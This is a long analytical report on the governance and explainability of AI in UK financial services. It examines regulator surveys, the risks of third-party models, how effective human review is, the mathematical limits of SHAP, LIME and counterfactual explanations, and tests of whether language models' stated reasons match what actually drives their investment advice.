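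Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed at least one agent. Most of these agents recommend an action and leave a person to decide and carry it out. Only 2% of the firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. At a typical responding firm, then, an adviser would still decide whether the 61-year-old client puts 80% of her savings in equities. This caution is welcome, but it makes the adviser's review the main protection.

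### Firms know least about the systems they buy

In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms how well they understood their AI. Nearly half of those using it said they had only a "partial understanding", according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The law firm Linklaters connected this to firms' reliance on outside providers in *AI in financial services survey results shine light on third party risks*.

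In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms reported deep technical understanding of AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. These figures can't show whether understanding has improved since the earlier survey, which recorded a single answer for all of a firm's AI. Both surveys found that understanding was weakest for third-party systems, which now make up more than half of high-materiality systems.

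Even the 24% may be too high. On one reading, a firm that claims deep technical understanding of a language model it bought is claiming more than Anthropic claims for Claude. More likely, these firms mean that their staff know the system's design, test results and usual failures. That knowledge is valuable, but it wouldn't explain why one client got 80%.

Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for highly material third-party systems. The supplier describes how it built and tested the product and accepts certain obligations. Lewis Silkin's list of terms that firms negotiate includes audit rights and transparency about training data, model behaviour and limitations, which could help a validator check the system. Liability clauses may compensate the bank for bad advice, but only after someone notices that the advice was bad.

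A vendor can also change the model after the bank has tested it. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of outside experts that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, discussed this in February. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), firms may know little about a model's design or update schedule and have little control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. If a validator confirms in March that the model lowers the equity share for clients close to retirement, and the vendor updates the model in April, the March result applies to a version the bank no longer uses.

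When the survey asked about difficulties in governing AI, 54% of firms chose applying model risk principles to vendors' models, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34%. UK authorities now oversee four large cloud providers directly, but Wraight explains that this regime concerns resilience. It may help keep a bank's model running during a failure at Amazon or Microsoft, but it does not address whether the model's recommendations are good.

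### Validation without understanding

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was holding firms back from using AI: one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which does not attribute remarks to individuals, several participants said that traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. They thought its emphasis on how a model maps inputs to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models, and they wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system does. They added that agents also made the idea of a human in the loop harder to sustain.

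These are the opinions of several people at regulated firms, and the Bank did not endorse them. Those firms have an interest in lighter validation, since participants also said that caution in their risk departments could delay new systems. They disagreed on whether this caution was excessive. One cause was a shortage of people with the right skills. Still, participants generally supported the PRA's approach, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic.

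The participants are partly right on the central point. Nobody can trace how billions of parameters produce a portfolio, but a validator can still change facts about the client and rerun the model to see which ones affect the advice. The additional testing that participants call for could include this. A bank that can't interpret the model's parameters should still check which facts drive its advice.

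Firms may not be ready to rely on testing and monitoring. At a roundtable that the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) held in October 2025, heads of model risk and other participants from ten banks and building societies discussed the gaps that early experiments with AI had exposed. These included gaps in monitoring, validation and the inventory (the bank's list of its models). An incomplete inventory is a more basic failure than a weak test, because a validator won't examine a model she doesn't know the bank uses.

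The 2026 survey provides similar evidence. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval, review before deployment and checks on vendors were widespread, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. Legal 500 describes the finding more narrowly, as a comparison between controls on data risk before deployment and monitoring afterwards, so it may not apply to every kind of check. If the broader reading is correct, firms want to replace an inspection they can no longer perform with ongoing monitoring and periodic review, the checks they do least.

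According to the Bank of England's minutes of the June meeting, the leaders of the consortium's workshop on explainability presented an "outcomes-based definition", which focuses on understanding decision-making and on whether a system behaves as intended. They worked through a case study in quality assurance and pointed to features such as a human in the loop, *adversarial testing* (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and auditable documentation of decisions. Their analysis was nearly complete at the time. Members speak for themselves, not for their employers or the Bank.

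The definition has practical advantages. It gives a bank something it can test on a bought model, and the workshop sensibly wanted banks to test the whole system as well as its parts, because a vendor can update one component independently of the others. But it uses the word "explainability" very loosely. A bank could show that its model gives sensible portfolios to 1,000 clients, and that an adviser approved each one, without being able to tell any client why she got hers. Human review doesn't help explain a recommendation unless the reviewer has found out something about the reasons for it. A bank that calls such a system explainable is saying that it is reliable, which is a different and perhaps more useful property.

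Members also worried about proportionality. Firms often classify generative systems as high risk under SS1/23, and workshop participants suggested allowing for mitigating factors, such as strong governance and clear limits on use. One member doubted that complexity alone should decide the rating, since firms have long experience with complex models. The member saw unpredictable output as the newer problem. The distinction seems fair, because even a complex credit model normally gives the same applicant the same score twice.

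### What the FCA saw

Supervisors can check for themselves what a firm does. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It draws on supervisory work, the FCA's testing programmes for firms, and contributions from industry, consumer bodies and academics, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Its 20 short case studies are illustrative, so they show that a failing exists somewhere but not how common it is.

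According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI. Others deployed tools before arranging governance, so staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when risks emerged. An adviser at such a firm who thought 80% was too high could still refuse it for her own client, but she would have had nobody to tell that the model might be recommending too much to everyone.

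The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA's publication creates no new regulatory expectations, but that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to say who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable. A firm could name both people without showing that the oversight is meaningful.

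When firms explain their use of AI, the FCA is most concerned with what customers understand. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail. Customers should instead know when a firm is using AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA criticised firms that gave customers technical explanations they could not follow, and firms that assumed their AI's output was clear without testing it. By contrast, one firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

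This was a good test of clarity, but for a recommendation the firm would need a second test to check whether the stated reason was the actual one.

The FCA also objected to firms that concentrate on explaining how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes. Both the FCA and the consortium's workshop have moved towards putting outcomes ahead of explanations, which is a reasonable priority for a regulator with a duty to consumers. A SHAP chart is of little use to a borrower whose loan was unsuitable. But pension outcomes come too late to guide the firm when it gives the advice.

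### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Commercial surveys give a bleaker picture. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which the research business FT Longitude conducted for a report with Microsoft and SAS, a software company that sells risk and compliance products. Only 18% said they had fully operational, embedded processes for governing AI, and 42% lacked a defined "kill switch" for models that cross preset boundaries. Almost all (92%) reported at least one language model developed or running outside the bank's formal governance.

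In the UK survey, by contrast, 94% of firms reported firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. The two results are compatible, because a bank can have a written policy while its processes are still incomplete, and the commercial survey's question was harder to satisfy. The surveys also covered different populations. Companies that sell governance tools have an interest in finding poor governance and choose which questions to ask, while firms answering their own regulator have a reason to present themselves well. It is probably best to treat 94% as the share of firms that have written something down, and to give 18% little weight as an estimate for any particular country.

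In the same survey, 63% of the leaders said they would be willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The question was hypothetical, so the answers show the leaders' attitudes rather than what their banks do. They still suggest that many banks would apply for the sort of waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed, and that supervisors would have to be strict about what counts as "better".

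A less commercial source is the research arm of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance, which commissioned questionnaires and interviews between January and July 2026. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that more than half of the financial institutions surveyed saw explainability and operational risk as main challenges with agents. 13% had adopted agents, compared with 80% of the UK firms that answered their survey in full. The gap may be partly due to how each survey defined an agent and who responded.

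### How often does the reviewer say no?

A firm can truthfully report human approval if an adviser signs off every portfolio, even if she signs without reading. To know whether this approval step catches errors, the firm would need to know how many bad recommendations reached the adviser and how many she stopped.

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 recommendations and changes 10. If 8 of the 200 were bad and she changed all 8, she caught every error and also altered two sound recommendations. If 20 were bad and she caught the same 8, the other 12 went to clients. Her override rate is 5% in both cases, so only an independent review of the recommendations she approved would show which case occurred.

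Banks can partly test their loan officers' overrides of a model, because they see whether loans are repaid. Decisions to lend against the model's advice are much easier to check than decisions to refuse. Suppose officers refuse 30 applicants the model recommended and lend to 20 it would have refused. The bank will eventually learn how many of the 20 defaulted, and it can compare that number with the model's forecast for them. It gets no such record for the 30 unless it lends to a random sample of them anyway and accepts the possible losses.

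Overrides of a language model's advice are harder to count. An adviser who dislikes a recommended 80% allocation may change it to 60% and approve the result, which a log of only approvals and refusals would record as an approval. She may also retype the prompt until she gets a portfolio she likes.

The accounts of the 2026 survey by Legal 500, Lewis Silkin and Wraight don't report how often reviewers reject or change recommendations from any source, or compare results with and without overrides. They therefore can't show whether human approval works in these firms. This matters because the firms justify much of their caution about agents by pointing out that people keep the final decision.

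Reviewers may also be losing their independent view of the case. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* (2025) record that in October 2025 members raised concerns about overreliance on language models to summarise documents or research without human accountability. They were speaking generally, but the risk applies to an adviser who reads a model's summary of the client's file before she approves a model's portfolio. If the summary leaves out the client's plan to buy a house next year, she has no reason to object to the portfolio, and the firm's records will still show a careful human review.

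### What consumers know about their own position

People who ask a chatbot at home have no such reviewer, and many of them are new to investing. In a speech on 19 October, the FCA said that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). "Help" could cover anything from asking what an equity fund is to asking which one to buy, so the figure doesn't show how many acted on a recommendation, and it excludes investors over 40.

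Only 40% of consumers recognised that they have no recourse after acting on advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The other 60% may include people who were unsure or had never thought about it, as well as people who believed they were protected. All of them have less reason to check the advice first, because they don't know that they would bear the whole loss.

The FCA has asked AI providers for clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers. These could correct a mistaken belief about compensation if people read them, but they would not help the client judge whether 80% is too much. The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, commissioned by the FCA's board and published in July 2026, suggested a new public-interest tool to improve people's financial capability, but the FCA decided to build on existing work instead. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee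 in October that the regulatory perimeter may eventually have to shift, and that this was a question for society and Parliament, not for the FCA alone.

Consumers using personal agents would also need to check whether commercial interests influenced a recommendation. In a joint statement on 30 October, the FCA and three other UK regulators asked businesses that develop or deploy such agents to consider how they disclose these interests. A client can compare an agent's stated reasons with her own circumstances and find nothing wrong, even if the agent ranked a fund first because of a payment from its provider. She could discover this only if someone told her or if she could test what influenced the recommendation.

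## What explanation methods can and cannot prove

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are the main tools for explaining the scores of opaque credit models. They are called *post hoc explanations* because firms compute them after the score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, UK firms used SHAP and feature importance most.

All of these tools run the model on altered versions of an applicant's file and then summarise the results. The runs are good evidence about the model, but most of the problems come from the summary, because models that behave very differently can produce the same few numbers.

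### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the applicant's score among the facts about her, known as *features*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

A hypothetical lender's model uses only income and debt to score applicants from 0 to 1, where higher is better. An applicant with a good income and little debt scores 0.9. With neither fact known, the score is 0.2, the average for a reference group of past applicants. With only her income known, it is 0.4, and with only her debt known, it is 0.3. The software calculates the 0.4 by keeping her income, substituting each reference applicant's debt in turn, and averaging the model's scores.

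SHAP then goes through every order in which the two facts could arrive:

- Income first: income raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4, adding 0.2. Debt then raises it to 0.9, adding 0.5.
- Debt first: debt raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, adding 0.1. Income then raises it to 0.9, adding 0.6.

On average, income adds 0.4 and debt adds 0.3. These are their SHAP values, and they sum to the whole rise of 0.7. For a model with *d* features, the value of feature *j* is

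$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *j*, and *v(S)* is the average score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the group *S* comes before *j*. With two features, it is always one half.

A model with 20 features has more than a million possible groups of features, so the software usually tests only a sample of them. But for models built from decision trees, *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* explains that a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the exact values without sampling.

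Low debt helps this applicant mainly because she also has a good income. A loan officer would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the two SHAP values, even if they were exact. Debt adds 0.1 without income and 0.5 with it, and its SHAP value of 0.3 is an average that matches neither case.

A customer is even more likely to misread SHAP figures. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce a sample message from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which driving history had a "40% impact" on a premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. SHAP compares a driver's car with the cars of a reference group, so the 30% doesn't show what she would pay if she bought a particular other car. She might still conclude that a different car would save her up to 30%.

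Mixing values from different people is a further weakness. If the software combines a surgeon's income with a student's age and job, the model scores someone who probably doesn't exist. Its output can be almost arbitrary, since no real case ever tested it, but the software still includes it in the average.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) describes how the model scores files similar to one applicant's. The software makes many slightly altered copies of her file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that each extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.02. It is a surrogate model that applies only to files similar to hers.

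LIME fits a simple formula to the model's decisions on altered copies of an application, and someone has to choose how much the copies vary. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and an applicant's debts are at 60%. If the copies range from 55% to 65%, the model refuses all of them, and LIME gives debt no weight, even though debt was the only reason for the refusal. If they range from 20% to 100%, debt gets a large weight. Both formulas describe the model reasonably well within their own ranges, but only the one from the wider range would help the applicant.

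In theory, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that practical software searches nearby for any altered version of the borrower's file that gets a different result, instead of finding the smallest change. Such a file shows the borrower one change that would have worked but guarantees nothing about any other file, so a smaller change might also have worked. Which change counts as smallest is also partly a matter of choice, because there is no natural way to compare £5,000 of extra income with one fewer dependant.

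A counterfactual proves that one particular altered file would get a different result from the current model, but borrowers need to know more than that. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars, has 4,000 in her account and learns that she would get the loan if she had 14,000. She plans to save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that saving more than the target won't hurt her chances, and that the target will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that similar applicants need to make a similar change.

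The explanation supports none of this. The researchers show part of the boundary between the two outcomes of a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees. There, a person who worked more hours than the counterfactual recommended would fall back into the group with the unfavourable result. A bank might never use a model with such an odd boundary for loans, but the applicant can't tell whether it does.

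### Different models with the same explanation

The invented lender has two competitors. For the same applicant, their models behave quite differently, but all three produce identical SHAP values.

| What the model knows | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Income alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Debt alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
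| SHAP value of income | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP value of debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At Lender B, debt adds 0.3 to the score regardless of income, which is how most people would read the chart. At Lender C, the applicant's debt record lowers the score when considered alone but raises it by 0.7 once her income is known. A validator who sees only the chart's values of 0.4 and 0.3 can't tell which of the three models produced them.

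*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about every method that is both *complete* and *linear*, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the score and the average score. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, the method recovers those effects. Suppose a validator uses SHAP values to judge whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The theorem shows that no rule based on those values is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. If her rule detects a falling score at least 80% of the time for every model, it will be right at most 20% of the time for some models with a rising score.

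The proof is by construction. For any SHAP value and any behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues can build a model that has both. They keep the model's behaviour near her fixed and adjust its outputs for people far from her until the average over the reference group produces the chosen SHAP value.

This requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's own value, while some of the reference group lie further away. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet both conditions. A validator can rely on SHAP for a linear scorecard because it doesn't meet both, though she could also read the scorecard directly.

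The theorem covers the worst case, and banks don't design their real models to mislead anyone, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five sets of tabular data, one of which concerned credit approval. For 20 cases in each set, they checked whether SHAP values could be used to tell if the output would rise or fall when a feature increased, and which features the output was sensitive to. In almost every experiment, SHAP was about as accurate as guessing. LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks and no better than guessing on others, and there was no way to know in advance which it would be. The networks were small and only one data set involved credit, so a bank that uses a different kind of model can't take its error rate from these experiments, but it has good reason to measure that rate.

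In a 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues asked whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. "We refused you because your score was below the cut-off" is faithful, but the applicant learns nothing new from it. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if the models that remain possible after it are, as a group, less able to fit randomly assigned labels than the models that were possible before. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can match the given values for one applicant and still produce almost any output for everyone else. SHAP values become informative if the depth has a known limit. Counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, but they are informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

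Bilodeau's theorem shows that a validator needs to know more about the model than its SHAP values. Based on the later paper, she can ask for the maximum depth of the trees or a limit on how sharply the score can move. A developer can usually supply the depth easily. The definition is strict, though, and an explanation that fails it may still be true of the applicant in question.

Both groups also suggest more direct evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many times someone must run a model to find out whether its output depends on certain features. Their example assumes the output can't change faster than its inputs, and tests whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. Roughly 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs are enough for a single feature, such as debt, because there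 are no combinations to check. The guarantee doesn't extend to decision trees, whose output can jump at any threshold, but running them on altered files is still informative.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

A bank's developers and the colleagues who debug its models both want to find faults, but a bank and an applicant it has refused often want different things from an explanation. The applicant may use it to contest the decision, so the bank has an interest in giving one she can't contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc methods leave the bank enough choices to do this without making a false calculation.

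Whoever produces an explanation can choose the method, and that choice can affect the result. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 features, whereas a counterfactual method gave its largest weight to the ninth. Each method also has settings, such as the size of the region LIME uses.

Counterfactuals give a bank an especially wide choice of explanations. On the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records with 20 features, a commonly used opaque model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. A bank could tell a refused applicant to borrow less, save more or change her job, and all three explanations might be true. If her age or some other awkward fact was also decisive, the bank could leave it out.

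SHAP values depend just as much on the reference group. For example, a lender might compare a 22-year-old it refused only with other applicants aged 22. Her age then gets a SHAP value of exactly zero, because swapping it for the age of anyone in the group changes nothing. This would happen even if the model penalised youth heavily and the software worked as intended.

Finally, the bank chooses the model, which can affect the explanation. On medical data, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet could have different SHAP values for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model worked for another. Researchers have also shown that developers can deliberately build models that make harmful decisions but produce explanations that look harmless.

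An outside examiner could object to a choice of explanation only by showing that another was more correct, but Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation. At Lender A, income and debt jointly produced the applicant's score, and splitting that joint effect equally is a convention, though a sensible one.

Some researchers conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a supervisor who suspects discrimination, because she can change an applicant's age and see whether the output changes. But ignoring the explanations seems too strong, since they can suggest what to test first, particularly if the model has hundreds of features. A supervisor could also prescribe the explanation method, settings and reference group in advance, which would remove much of the bank's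 discretion, although the bank would still choose the model.

The argument applies only when the parties have opposed interests, so it doesn't cover a bank's internal debugging. A developer who finds that SHAP gives a large weight to the day of the week has learned something useful, even if the exact figure is questionable. The validator falls between these two cases, because she works for the bank but her job is to find faults in its models. She should at least choose the reference group herself.

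### How stable the reasons are in credit models

More recent work has examined how the reasons can change without any manipulation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a model, trained on the German Credit data, that refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice with high confidence. When the researchers repeated the explanation procedure, the reasons for her refusal varied substantially.

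SHAP explanations can disagree for two reasons. SHAP software that samples gives slightly different values each time it runs, and a bank that retrains its model may get one that is just as accurate but works differently inside. In the paper's tests, retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on smaller data sets, and sampling caused more on larger ones. The sampling used 100 reference cases, as SHAP's own tutorials often do, so an ordinary user would get similar results.

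Stability is usually measured by how much each feature's importance score changes, which can miss changes in the order of the features. If three features score 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, a shift of 0.02 looks trivial but can reverse their order. People mostly read explanations as a ranked list of what mattered most, so a refused applicant might get a different main reason on Tuesday than she would have on Monday.

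*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) gives a more reassuring result for some variables. It compared variable rankings across different models of credit card default, using data from Taiwan. The variables with the most and the least predictive power tended to keep their ranks, while others moved around a lot. The paper advises extra scrutiny before a bank uses a highly ranked but unstable variable in explanations for customers or reports to regulators. With only one data set, it can't show how many of a typical bank's stated reasons rely on unstable variables.

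A validator could apply the advice by repeating the explanation with new samples and with retrained versions of the model, then checking which reasons recur. For tree-based models, TreeSHAP would remove the sampling noise but not the disagreement between equally accurate models. It would also return 0.3 for debt at Lender A every time, even though that value predicts neither case.

A stable, faithful explanation can also mislead people about the world outside the model. Suppose a lender's model is given the total paid into an applicant's account each month and the amount that came from occasional transfers from relatives. The rest is her salary, and only salary affects whether she repays. A good model will subtract the transfers from the total to recover her salary, so it uses the transfers even though they have no connection with default. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*.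 According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give weight to suppressor variables. The explanation correctly shows that the model used the transfers, but the applicant would be wrong to conclude that money from her mother makes her a worse risk, and a validator would be wrong to treat the variable as a mistake and remove it.

### Adding the missing information

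In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called an *explanation card*, which adds to the usual explanation a statement of which conclusions a reader may draw from it. Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on Deutschmark-era German data. The applicant learns from the usual explanation that she could get the loan by saving 100 marks. She also learns from the card that any larger sum will work, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

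This is much more useful than the counterfactual alone, and the researchers prove that a counterfactual that holds throughout a stated region is informative in their technical sense. The region has to be large enough to matter, so the card reports its size. This example is easy, however, because a developer can read such regions off the branches of a decision tree. Establishing them for a large neural network would be harder.

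The SHAP example uses a model that predicts heart disease. A chart of SHAP values for similar patients rose with age, so a doctor would infer that the predicted risk rises with age. But when the researchers changed only one patient's age, the prediction fell. The values of other features had changed along with age, and the chart for age didn't include those changes. The researchers' card shows how far the prediction moves when age changes. If the range is too wide, the doctor knows not to draw conclusions from the chart.

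The card repairs the explanation by adding the results of a direct test. The bank both runs the test and writes the card, so the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe remains. But the card commits the bank to a claim that others can check. If the bank promises on the card to approve anyone with savings above a certain sum and no checking account, a single refused applicant who meets those conditions can prove the claim wrong.

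The researchers also think that cards could help developers meet the EU AI Act's requirement that firms be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. In 2025 they had found it hard to imagine that these methods, in their current form, could be appropriate under the Act, including its right to an explanation in Article 86. Courts don't have to accept their reading of the law, but a bank that plans to send refused borrowers a bare list of SHAP values should take the mathematical objection seriously.

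### Using a model that people can read

A bank could avoid much of this by using a model that needs no separate explanation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using such models in high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post hoc explanations, which she called "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). Her position is hard to refute. If a simple explanation matched a complex model for every applicant, the bank could use the explanation to decide on loans and discard the model. If it doesn't match, some applicants get the wrong reasons, and they can't tell this from the explanation.

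This objection is strongest against SHAP and LIME when banks present them as accounts of how a model decides. A counterfactual is a narrower claim that a particular change to a file would change the result, and that can be exactly true of any model.

Scorecards and short decision trees are the familiar alternatives. Another is the *generalised additive model*, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. A given amount of debt then contributes the same amount whatever the applicant's income, as at Lender B, and each of her SHAP values differs from the value on the corresponding curve only by a constant. A loan officer can see from the debt curve how another £1,000 of debt would change the model's output.

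A purely additive model, however, can't do what Lender A's model does, which is to count low debt in a borrower's favor mainly when her income is good. If low debt really does predict repayment mainly at good incomes, the additive model will misjudge some borrowers. The main reply to Rudin is that opaque models may predict better because they can pick up combinations of facts that simpler ones miss, and that a borrower who can't repay gains little from a clear account of why she got the loan. The waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose relies on the same reasoning.

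Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that insurance supervisors have suggested a compromise in which an insurer could use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. In lending, a model that staff can read would make the decision, and staff would use the opaque model to find where the readable one goes wrong. If the opaque model consistently gave low debt more weight for people with good incomes, the developers could add that combination to the readable model and show it to the validator.

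Readable models still leave some room for manipulation, because the bank chooses the features and the training data. A rule that penalises certain postcodes may be clear and still unfair. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them where the parties' interests conflict. An applicant or her lawyer could at least see the rule and object to it. For ordinary credit decisions, that seems a good enough reason to make the readable model the default and ask the bank to justify anything more opaque.

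### Why the methods transfer poorly to language models

A credit model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number. The 61-year-old client who asks a language model about her savings writes a few paragraphs and gets back a portfolio with an argument for it. All three methods need a fixed list of inputs or a single numerical output, and this exchange has neither.

SHAP needs a list of features. If each word of a client's message counts as one, a 300-word message has 2 to the power of 300 possible groups of words, and most of them are nonsense. Removing "not" from "I do not need this money before I retire" reverses the fact, whereas removing a value from a table only makes a fact unknown. There is also no obvious reference group to take replacement words from.

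Treating whole facts as features works better, but somebody must first decide what the facts are. "My husband's pension should cover the bills" could count as information about income, marital status, the need for cash or her confidence. Changing one fact can also make the text contradict itself. If a client's age is changed to 35, for example, the text may still say she is four years from retirement and has three grandchildren. LIME has the same difficulty with its slightly altered copies. Changing one word may leave the meaning intact or reverse it, so there is no reliable measure of how close two messages are.

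A counterfactual is easier to produce, since anyone can rewrite the message and ask again. But a language model often gives different answers to the same input. If the recommendation drops from 80% equities to 70% after an edit, the edit may not be the cause, so the checker has to compare averages over many runs.

The model's output is just as awkward for SHAP, which divides up a number, so a checker must choose one, such as the equity share or the probability of the next piece of text. The equity share is useful, but breaking it down leaves the accompanying argument unexamined. If the argument claims that four years is long enough to recover from a market fall, dividing the 80% among her age, horizon and risk tolerance would not show whether that claim affected the recommendation. The probability of the next piece of text is even further from what she wants to know. Breaking it down might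 show which words in her message made "80" likelier than "70" after the model had already written half a sentence in favour of shares.

The mathematical results are not encouraging either. SHAP values describe a model's behaviour well when each feature has a separate effect, but in ordinary language the effect of a word depends heavily on the words around it. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, but when they tested images, with single pixels as the features, every method they tried was comparable to guessing. They suspected that some methods had done better on tables because the models trained on them can be quite simple; large language models are far more complex. Singapore's central bank, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, has observed a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI's output.

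A firm can get around part of the problem by controlling the input. If its system enters every client's details into a form with fixed fields and requests only percentages from the language model, a checker can vary one field at a time or fit a surrogate model to the answers, as Ross and Lo did. The results describe how the language model responds to that form. It may respond differently when a client tells a chatbot about her husband's pension in her own words.

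## Tests of whether a language model's stated reasons match what drives its advice

A validator can change facts about a client, rerun the language model, and compare the facts that changed its advice with the reasons it gave. Researchers have recently done much of this for portfolios. Others have added misleading hints to exam questions to see whether a model's reasoning mentions them, or have looked inside the network for the causes of an answer.

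### How far one fact dominates a portfolio

Ross and Lo gave four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, the same 1,000 invented client profiles. They generated the profiles by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads each characteristic evenly over its range and keeps the characteristics almost unrelated. A wealthy 30-year-old is therefore about as common in the sample as a wealthy 70-year-old. This differs from real populations, but it allows the effect of age to be separated from the effect of wealth.

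The researchers grouped the menu's 20 products, which ranged from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, into seven asset classes. They fitted a separate surrogate to the model's percentages for each class, calculated how much each fact contributed to the surrogate's predictions, and scaled the results into shares that add up to 1.

Their measure of dominance, *feature concentration*, is the sum of the squared shares:

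$$FC=\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j^2$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the share of fact *j* and *k* is the number of facts. Suppose a profile has only four facts, and risk tolerance has a share of 0.88 while age, income and time horizon have 0.04 each. The squares are 0.7744 and three times 0.0016, so the concentration is about 0.78. If all four facts counted equally, it would be 0.25, and if only one counted, it would be 1.

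The actual concentration for GPT-4o's equity allocations was 0.780. The surrogate's R² was 0.882, so it accounted for about 88% of the variation in those allocations. A surrogate that predicts the allocations badly is little help in finding what drives them. When R² and concentration are both high, a rule based on very few facts reproduces most of the advice. In this case the rule was roughly that aggressive clients get shares and conservative clients get bonds.

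The text of the paper puts risk tolerance at 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models. The appendix has slightly lower figures for equities in two of them:

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in equity share | The same, with web search | Similarity of clients' portfolios | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
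| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

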